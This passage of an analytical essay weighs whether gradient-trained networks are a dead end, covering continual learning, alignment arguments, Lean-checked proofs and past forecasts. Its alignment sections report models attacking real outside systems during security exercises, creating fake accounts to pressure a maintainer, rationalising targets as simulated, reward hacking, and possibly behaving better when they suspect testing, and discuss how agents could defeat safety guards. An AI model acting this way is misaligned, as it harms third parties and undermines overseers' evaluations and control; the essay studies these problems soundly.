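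These figures understate how well systems do on the assignments they reach. A system that passed three quarters of those would pass about 46% of all assignments and complete 24% of the tasks, because after a failure it never reaches the later assignments in that task. The completion rate also doesn't separate learning from ability, whereas Asawa and colleagues' gain does.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks supplies some of the feedback that Sutton says language models lack. In June 2026, he argued that generative AI cannot make real discoveries because it cannot evaluate its own outputs. A check can evaluate them instead, but only on tasks for which people have built one. This learning also stops when the model is released.

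Some companies do update models from use. Javed mentions the coding company Cursor, which collects data from many users of its autocomplete model and updates the weights in one large batch. He accepts this as continual learning but considers it inefficient, because someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with 100,000 other users who want it to learn other things.

### Changing the weights in use

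Test-time training, which helped with the ARC puzzles, changes a model's weights for each task, but systems that use it usually discard the changes before the next task. They would have to keep the useful changes to count as learning continually.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin et al., 2025) addresses forgetting in a language model that has a large bank of memory slots. When the model is trained on new facts, the method changes only the slots that those facts use unusually heavily. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11% with this method, compared with 89% after ordinary training, and it learned the new facts equally well.

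Nested learning, which Behrouz and colleagues at Google proposed in 2025, changes the architecture. In an ordinary transformer, the context changes with every token, but the weights stay fixed after training. The new design adds parts that update at intermediate speeds, so information can pass gradually from short-term to long-term storage. Their models had at most about 1.3 billion weights and predicted text somewhat better than transformers of similar size. These results are promising, but they provide little evidence about whether such a system could keep learning on the job for months.

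Continual learning already helps in narrower uses. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that predict maintenance needs at Bosch, where 25 product configurations arrived over five years and storing all the old sensor data was impractical. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives, including ordinary further training.

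Nobody has shown that a large language model can keep learning in its weights for years without forgetting. But these results make it hard to argue that gradient-trained networks could never gain this ability, and Sutton himself assumes in his plan that they can.

Updating a system's weights after training is also undesirable in some cases. If a refund agent's weights changed after every conversation, the airline would soon be using a system that nobody had tested, and dishonest customers could try to teach it bad habits. Notes are safer in this respect because the airline can read them and delete the bad ones.

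### Slow learners with many copies

A network that learns by updating its weights needs far more data than a person does. By a common estimate, a child hears at most about 100 million words by age 13. The K2 Team's largest model trained on about 150,000 times that many tokens. The comparison is rough, since the child also sees and touches things, while the model learns about many more subjects. Networks can learn much faster in context, as Astra's efficient play on ARC-AGI-3 shows.

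Slow learning matters less if many people can use the result. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours to learn a skill, and a network needs 1,000 times as long, or a million hours. If ten million people use copies of the network, the training comes to six minutes per user. Sutton also expects copying to save a great deal, and told Patel that copying would be much more important than learning from people.

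Copying does not help with knowledge that only one user needs. If a new employee takes a month to learn how a particular office works, a network that needed 1,000 times as much experience would take 83 years. The system has to learn this kind of knowledge quickly, and at present it can do so only through its context and notes.

Notes work well for facts and procedures that someone can write down, but less well for physical skills. Javed gives the example of people who lose their sense of where their limbs are and at first cannot walk. They can learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet, and written instructions could not replace that practice. A robot with an unusually worn joint may have the same problem, unless its developers included that kind of wear in its training.

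## Whether trained networks can be given the aims their makers intend

A system could keep learning for years and still pursue something its makers never wanted. Some critics think any powerful system built with current methods will pursue unintended aims. In their argument, the property P is having the intended aims. An aim here is whatever best predicts how a system will act in situations its training did not cover, and it need not involve wishes or feelings.

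### Grown, not designed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. LeCun and Marcus doubt that language models can match human intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI that surpasses it. A review on the legal site Lawfare quotes their claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone on Earth will die. The argument behind this has four steps:

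1. Engineers grow a network instead of designing it. Gradient descent sets the weights, and nobody can read an aim off them.
2. Training selects behaviour. The loss depends only on the network's outputs, so any inner workings that produce good outputs will do.
3. Many different aims lead to the same outputs in training and to different ones elsewhere, so the network is unlikely to end up with the intended aim.
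4. Greater ability does not correct a wrong aim. It only makes the system better at pursuing it.

The argument's main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and a taste for sweet food helped because it led them to ripe fruit. But people ended up wanting the sweetness itself, and they now make sweeteners with no calories.

The airline's refund agent shows how training can favour the wrong aim. Suppose an automatic check rewards the agent during training. The agent could learn to aim at paying passengers what the airline owes them, or at passing the check. If the check is always right, it earns the same reward either way. But if the check rejects the correct answer on 2% of requests and would accept some wrong answer to each of them, an agent with the first aim earns 98% of the possible reward and an agent with the second earns 100%. Researchers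 call the second kind of behaviour reward hacking. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its tests of cyber capabilities.

The third step is the weakest. Several rules can fit the same training data, as with Marcus's copying network. Which one a network learns depends partly on its design and training, and engineers can change both. The evolution analogy leaves this out. Natural selection had no plan, whereas developers can inspect the results and change the training, more as dog breeders do. So the argument shows that training may not produce the intended aim, but it doesn't show that training cannot produce it.

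Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that nobody knows which preferences to build in, and that trial and error will not help. Soares argues in a Future of Life Institute interview, *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025), that people get no second attempt with a superintelligence. If he is right, a system that works has to work the first time, which is an extremely demanding version of the premise Need. This also makes the theory hard to test, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticise the book's evidence for that reason in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025).

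### Narrow training with broad effects

Some experiments support the idea that training can produce behavior developers did not train for. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time to a selected set of open questions about other subjects. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training examples said that the insecure code was for a security class.

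*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises follow-up experiments in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless tips on extreme sports had the same broad effect on models from several companies. The models could still refuse plainly harmful requests, so a test made up of such requests might miss the change. In one experiment, the simplest kind of adjustment to the weights, a column of numbers multiplied by a row, was enough to produce the effect. For a table of 5,000 by 5,000 weights, such an adjustment can change all 25 million weights but takes only 10,000 numbers to specify.

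These results suggest that it is hard to change one behavior in a trained network without changing others. But they also count against the idea that a trained network's aims are arbitrary. The training seems to have strengthened a general pattern of careless or malicious advice, and the classroom version suggests that the apparent purpose of the code mattered more than the code itself. Good conduct might spread in the same way.

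The spread is also partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that it was broad but uneven across questions, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict how well it would answer each question afterwards. They also tried different training schedules, but none clearly taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere. As a remedy, other researchers have tried adding a term to the loss that penalises the model for drifting from its original answers.

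### Attacks on real systems during tests

Betley and colleagues used deliberately bad examples, but in 2026, models that had gone through their developers' normal training also did serious things nobody wanted.

Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

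Anthropic first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models regularly described the internet as a simulation in their chains of thought. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. It went ahead much less often when given signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

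AISI had a similar incident in July, in tests with internet access deliberately enabled and the usual safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

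Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident for AISI with a simulated internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With enough of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every run. When the summary also included an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

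The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. The researchers call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably directed at finishing the task.

These findings fit the second and third steps of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harm but did not act on it during a long and difficult task. Anthropic's checks before release missed the problem, a failure that Boiten might have expected given his doubts about testing. However, the findings do not show the strange new aims that Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise in its four incidents, and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

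### Whether newer models do better

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined why it did not try in the other runs.

| Model | Runs with an attack | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
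| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did far better than it, while OpenAI's models got worse from one generation to the next. GPT-5.5's zero is not very reassuring, because it mostly held back when an attack looked impractical. Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it wrote, correctly, that its tool results were fabricated. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra was less likely overall than Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

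The good Claude results have a similar weakness. The newer models suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct, and they may behave better when they do. Suppose a model never attacks when it suspects such a test, suspects one in a share s of runs, and attacks in a share u of the others. Then

observed attack rate = (1 − s) × u

If Opus 5 were as ready to attack as Mythos 5, attacking in 60% of the runs where it didn't suspect a test, it would have to suspect a test in about 98% of runs to bring its overall attack rate down to 1%. If it suspected a test in 80% of runs, its attack rate in the other runs would be 5%, and most of the improvement would be real. But nobody can reliably measure how often a model suspects a test, since it may not write down every suspicion.

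The results also depend on the scenario tested. In Anthropic's replication of its own worst incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Both sets of tests show a large improvement, but AISI's alone would give a far too optimistic picture of how rare the behaviour has become.

### Low risk, mostly for want of ability

In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, meaning conduct that departs from what their makers intend, as "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's earlier rating was "very low". According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's argument begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

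METR reviewed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review of the company's internal report was fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing.

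This is weak reassurance, because a safeguard that works only while models lack the skill to get around it will have to be replaced as they improve.

This evidence shows that present methods had not succeeded by 2026, at least for models under pressure to finish a hard task, but it does not show that they cannot succeed. The premise Lack is true only if something about gradient descent prevents a network from acquiring the intended aims, and nobody has proved that anything does. Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic found that adding more alignment training to the reinforcement learning stage reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept out of training. Developers may fix a fault without understanding its cause, but they will have trouble confirming that they have. Anthropic could not find a single root cause of the fault in Mythos 5, so it cannot yet be sure that the fault is gone.

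### Prediction without goals

One response is to build systems that have no aims to get wrong. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose what they call Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without acting. Yoshua Bengio is one of the founders of deep learning. The system would consider many theories T that might explain its data, give each a probability, and average their predictions. It could also serve as a guard on an ordinary agent by estimating

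P(harm from an action) = Σ over T of P(T given the data) × P(harm if T is true)

and blocking the action if the result is too high.

The security incidents show why an agent should average the probability of harm across theories. Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that a target is simulated, in which case an attack does no harm, and 10% likely that it is real, in which case an attack is 95% likely to do harm. The average probability of harm is 9.5%, far above any sensible limit, but an agent that considered only the more likely theory would put it at zero and attack.

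Nobody can list every possible theory, so Bengio and colleagues would train neural networks to approximate the sum over all of them. The proposal changes what the networks learn to do, but gradient-trained networks remain central to it.

An obvious objection is that a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and repeat, much as a harness already does with a language model. Companies that want work done would have a strong reason to write that program.

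Using the predictor only as a guard avoids this problem, but a persistent agent can search for the guard's mistakes. If the guard wrongly passes one harmful proposal in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 1,000 harmful proposals has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of getting at least one through.

### Guarantees from a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes a safety guarantee that does not depend on the network's aims. In this approach, a world model describes how the system's actions could affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines exactly which effects are unacceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not. The world model need only include the possible effects that matter to the specification, but it must include all of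 them and overestimate the danger where those effects are uncertain.

A neural network can still propose the plans or write the control program in such a system, and the verifier can check the network's output without examining its weights. If this worked, it would refute the premise No addition, because developers would have made a system safe without first giving its network the right aims.

The main difficulty is that the proof is about the world model, and the harm happens in the world. If the verifier limits the chance of a violation to ε, and the world model has a probability δ of being wrong in some way that matters, then

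chance of a violation ≤ ε + δ

If ε is one in a billion and δ is 1%, the total is still about 1%. Lowering it would take better knowledge of the world, not more work on the proof, and nobody knows how to get δ anywhere near one in a billion for a system that deals with people.

Narrower specifications are easier to write and check. For example, "This program sends nothing outside the test network" is exact, and ordinary security software can enforce it whatever the model's aims. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. But the people who ran those exercises thought the environments were isolated. Their picture of the test network was a small world model, and it was wrong about a connection to the outside.

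## What proof checkers contribute to AI's results in mathematics and software

A mathematical proof depends only on definitions and the rules of logic, not on facts about the outside world, so a computer can check it completely. Some of AI's most striking results of 2026 were in mathematics, and many came with a computer-checked proof. These results may therefore be successes of hybrid systems, which combine a neural network with a program that follows explicit rules, more than of neural networks alone. Gary Marcus, who has long argued for hybrids, interprets them this way.

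### How a model works with a proof checker

The usual checker is Lean, a programming language for mathematics that Leo de Moura introduced in 2013. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof reduces every step to the basic rules of logic, so a program can check it. A proof can also use any theorem in mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems that more than 700 people have helped write.

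Suppose a model has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. Lean displays what is known, m = a + a and n = b + b, and the goal, which is to find a c such that m + n = c + c. If the model proposes c = a × b, Lean rejects the step and shows the equation it could not establish. The harness passes this message back to the model, which then tries c = a + b. The equation now follows by rearranging the terms, and Lean accepts the proof. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) shows that typing "sorry" in place of a proof closes any goal, even a false one, so a finished proof must not contain it.

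Proof checking makes a weak prover useful. A model might prove a certain kind of theorem on only 1% of its attempts. Alone, it would be nearly useless, because a mathematician would have to read about a hundred proofs to find a good one. If Lean checks the proofs instead, the system can make 300 independent attempts, with a 95% chance that at least one passes. The system may still find no proof, but it hardly ever returns a false one.

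Lean can also serve as the automatic check when a model is trained with reinforcement learning. What the model learns this way stays in its weights, so it can later write good proofs without a checker.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) explains it in terms of chance. Suppose each whole number x above 1 had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime. That would give about 78,627 primes up to a million. The actual count is 78,498, or 129 fewer. According to the hypothesis, the error in this estimate for primes up to n never grows much faster than the square root of n, which is 1,000 when n is a million.

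On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of who did what. Alpöge had himself and Claude combine two different ideas in a simplified "toy" setting, and then found the corresponding situation for the primes. From there, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

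Alpöge gives the example of an older argument by Stepanov, which proves a relative of the hypothesis by using multiplicity, roughly the number of times that an equation has the same solution. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude considered imitating the argument with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a sum of length X, so a sum over a million numbers would use a thousand lifts. Alpöge says there were tens of such moments. He is an Anthropic employee, but the division of labour he describes is believable, with him choosing the direction and Claude supplying many of the ideas along the way.

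The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, about seven times the length of mathlib. Alpöge published no readable version, at first explaining that it would fill more than 250,000 pages. He later admitted that he was joking and the real length was about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Nobody could have refereed Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in the ordinary way, but volunteers checked it in a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two separate tools confirmed that his theorem was the same as mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.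 Two of these checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should give people insight they can share, and that this one has so far given them very little. Many mathematicians feel the same, and insight is a fair standard for mathematics. But a correct proof that nobody yet understands still shows that the AI system could find one.

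### Results from a single prompt

Alpöge and Claude worked together for months. OpenAI's release of 6 October involved much less guidance. It consisted of 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open problems, and most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a *Quanta* report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and the model made progress on 372, or roughly one in eleven. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. An average result took about three hours of computation on ChatGPT's most expensive plan. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs.

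About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them included Lean code. Aaronson notes more generally that no AI result with a Lean certificate has needed a retraction, while several without one have. The three withdrawals alone are weak evidence, because 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code and three picked at random would all lack it about 17% of the time (0.55³). A better reason to trust the certified results is that Lean would have rejected the wrong sign.

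### Marcus's reading

The day after OpenAI's October release, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the new model might be a real step toward AGI, or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no value outside mathematics. He complained that OpenAI had not even disclosed whether the model worked back and forth with Lean or wrote each proof in one go and had it checked afterwards.

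Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks current AI could not have managed it alone. In his view, it also took a brilliant mathematician, Lean, and a library that people had spent years building, and a field like medicine has nothing comparable to Lean or the library. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, a feat of brute force that did not lead to much else.

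He is right about the human guidance in this case, but the October results show that guidance is not always necessary. Leech and colleagues put at least three of those results at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. People did choose the problems, however, and the model made no progress on most of them.

His point about Lean is harder to assess, because Lean could help during the search, during training or only at the end. There is good evidence that models can search without it. Anthropic reports that Claude found an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it, all before there was a Lean version. More than half of OpenAI's manuscripts have no Lean code, which would be odd if the model had found those proofs by working in Lean. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who are Lean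 experts with no motive to play down Lean, write in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI has become "remarkably good" at proving theorems both formally and informally.

A model that writes proofs in plain English may have learned to do so in training, with Lean checking millions of its attempts. Outsiders do not know how much of this training OpenAI or Anthropic did. If they did it, Marcus can fairly say that a symbolic system trained the network, though the network itself would still have the skill.

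Proof checkers have existed for decades, but for most of that time people had to write the proofs. The recent change is that language models can write them too. Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres, says the formal version of his proof took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's system produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI-written proofs are often bloated, so the line counts exaggerate the difference.

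These hybrids count as repurposing because a gradient-trained network generates most of the new ideas. They refute the strongest form of the dead-end claim for mathematics, but they don't refute Marcus, who has always wanted to keep neural networks and add something to them. They even give his middle form of the claim some support, since the added checker let people trust 17 million lines nobody had read. But developers added the checker through the harness, without a new kind of network.

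### What else can be tested

Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude is a general model that also writes software. Marcus's comparison is more convincing if it is about the method. Making repeated attempts against a reliable check may work only in fields that have one, and he says he predicted in 2024 that such methods would help mathematics more than other fields.

Eliezer Yudkowsky draws nearly the same boundary and finds it alarming. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", and he notes that this includes making AI better at building AI. So he and Marcus disagree mainly about how much of the world can be definitely tested. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considers a possibility closer to Marcus's view, that AI could solve the hardest problems in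 mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Some tests are much slower than a proof checker. If a problem takes 300 attempts and Lean takes five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes about a day. If each attempt is a laboratory experiment that takes a week, the work takes nearly six years, unless the laboratory can run many at once.

A test can also be slightly wrong, and repeated attempts make this much worse. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and the check accepts all of these but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, it accepts 100 that are right and 99 that are wrong, so almost half of what passes is wrong even though the check is 99% accurate. Lean is close to exact, but few other fields have a comparable check. Some work can hardly be tested at all. It may take years to see whether a contract was well negotiated, and the two sides may never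 agree.

The boundary can move, however, because people can build new checks. Software is the most important case so far.

### Verified software from an unverified model

Programmers have long known how to prove things about programs, but doing so usually took too much work. For example, experts needed years to specify and verify seL4, an operating system core with only about 8,700 lines of code.

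In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library random inputs until something crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. Claude then had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the test program crash with a memory error. Such a proof covers every possible input, while random testing covers practically none of them, because the number of inputs has more than 150 million digits.

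The proofs total about 180 million lines for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. They cover the compiled machine instructions rather than the source code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. Claude could not prove that a faulty program was safe, and while working on the proofs it found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

Nobody has verified Claude, and verification tools for networks work only on far smaller models. That doesn't matter for these proofs, because if Claude writes a bad one, Rocq rejects it and Claude only has to try again. Boiten made an exception for this kind of hybrid, but it weakens his main argument more than calling it an exception implies. A network without separable parts can write ordinary programs that have them, and engineers can then specify, test and repair those programs piece by piece. The network therefore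 doesn't have to be dependable for this kind of work, as long as it is capable.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that either means what people think it means. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and a leading promoter of Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is 3 or more. Someone might enter it in Lean with a, b and c as "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

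That mistake would do no harm, since nobody could prove the result. The opposite mistake, which makes a false claim provable, is worse. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45. The model declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. In logic, anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

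Such errors are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, 89.5% of an agent's formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. OpenAI's October release has a milder version of the problem. According to Xena, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 results does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves a conjecture of Lech's that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always states the main theorem, but a reader who saw that it compiled could easily assume so.

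The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement is short and was already in mathlib. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

Proofs about programs also depend on someone describing the program accurately. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies in agreement, it essentially returned the textbook version of the method. That version passed every formal check but had little to do with Etcd. Anthropic's library proofs avoid this problem by working on the compiled code itself, but their guarantee is modest, because a library that garbled every file without crashing would also pass.

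The checker and the software around it can also have faults. Aaronson points out that bugs in Lean's core have allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and he thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such a bug. That is a good reason to use several independent checkers, as the volunteers did with Alpöge's proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer fuzz-tested a compression program that had a Lean proof. The tests exposed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting code the program needs to run, which was assumed to be correct in the proof.

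## What measured progress and past predictions show

People have been calling neural networks a dead end for more than half a century. Another way to judge the claim is to compare their forecasts with what happened.

### "Perceptrons" and the verdict of 1969

The best-known verdict that an AI approach was a dead end followed Minsky and Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969). The machines they analysed had a fixed layer of detectors, each connected to a limited number of points in a black-and-white picture. A single output node added up the detectors' weighted signals, and training could change only the weights.

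One of the book's theorems concerns telling whether the number of black points is odd. If the picture has n points, at least one detector has to look at all of them. The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose a perceptron solves the problem with detectors that look at no more than k points each. Subtract the threshold from its total vote, so that a positive total means "odd".
2. Shuffling the points does not change how many are black. The average total over all possible shuffles must therefore also be positive for odd numbers and not for even ones.
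3. That average depends only on m, the number of black points. It works out to a polynomial in m with no power higher than mᵏ.
4. As m goes from 0 to n, the polynomial has to switch between positive and not positive n times. A polynomial of degree k can switch at most k times, so k must be at least n.

*Perceptrons* proved that no single-layer perceptron can detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It also proved that detectors with a limited view cannot tell whether a figure is in one piece.

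Adding layers removes the first limit. The two-node network that solves the two-point problem can compare the first two points, a copy can compare the result with the third point, and so on, using n − 1 copies in all. But in 1969 nobody knew an efficient way to train networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert wrote that their "intuitive judgment" was that extending the perceptron to more layers was "sterile", and they called for research to confirm or reject this.

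Many people treated the guess as if it had been proved. *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, a chapter from a university course, compares the theorems with what people believed. For example, a proof that single-layer perceptrons cannot compute a particular function became the belief that neural networks cannot compute it. Competition for funding probably encouraged this misreading. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert later retold the episode as Snow White, with a sister representing symbolic AI who wants the Defense Department's research funds for herself and sends Minsky and Papert to kill her rival.

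A University of Washington timeline dates the training method for multilayer networks, backpropagation, to 1986. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, giving each hidden node a share of the blame:

error signal at a node = slope of its activation function × Σ (weight to a later node × that node's error signal)

The sum runs over all the nodes that the hidden node feeds. Gradient descent can then adjust the hidden weights too, if designers replace the on/off nodes with ones that have a usable slope. Today's networks still learn this way.

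The theorems about single-layer perceptrons remain true, but the guess about deeper networks was wrong. For 17 years, the lack of a known training method looked like a reason to think that none existed. Critics who say today that nobody can supply a missing property could be making the same mistake. This is only one case, though, and people have more reason to retell it than cases in which critics were right to dismiss a method.

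### Marcus's wall

In his March 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, Gary Marcus suggested that deep learning might already be close to diminishing returns, because larger models were improving little on measures such as truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He thought the method worked best when the stakes were low and rough results were good enough, and he recommended combining it with symbol manipulation.

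"Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", Gary Marcus's 2022 essay, did badly as a forecast about capability. GPT-4 appeared a year later and was much better at reasoning, without a proof checker or training to write long chains of thought. Marcus can reply that much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and tools, and that scale alone did very little for language models on Chollet's first set of puzzles. He was also right that false statements would remain a problem and that rules and symbols would prove useful. But his essay gave no date and no score that systems would fail to reach, so he can always say that the limit is still ahead.

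### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of researchers in March 2025. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Teun van der Weij, who posted a summary, counts 475 respondents, of whom 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies. Respondents could choose which themes to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI (AAAI, 2025). The 76% may therefore be a share of a smaller group with a special interest in AGI.

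The question was about the weakest form of the dead-end claim, that scale alone will not be enough, and not about whether researchers could extend current methods or would have to abandon them. News coverage blurred this distinction, as in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*. The article also narrowed "current AI approaches" to large language models.

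The survey's prediction has no deadline, and events since March 2025 have not tested it cleanly, because developers have increased scale and changed their methods at the same time. Critics and supporters can therefore disagree about whether scale or the new methods produced the gains. The reasons people gave are easier to judge. Francesca Rossi, a past president of the AAAI, says in IBM's *Beyond big models* that AI "still struggles with fundamental reasoning tasks". That reason now looks weak, at least in mathematics, although her conclusion could still be right.

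Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues against taking the survey to mean that AGI must be decades away. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers. If somebody invented a new approach in 2030, a leading company could quickly train a very large system with it. This assumes that the new approach would suit existing computers. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that a new approach's needs for energy, computing power and data are hard to predict, and calls forecasts that reach beyond such a change "quite vacuous".

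The closest thing to an update comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, which convenes a panel of experts every five years. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, the 12 members of this year's panel think that scaling produced the main advances of the past five years, but that good new data is running short and scaling has become too expensive. They expect the next phase to depend on better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. They agree with the AAAI respondents about scale, but the improvements they expect would all build on current systems.

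The study's own record is a reason for caution. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announces a November talk in which the panel's chair would revisit the 2021 panel's predictions and ask why insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

### Scoring the forecasts

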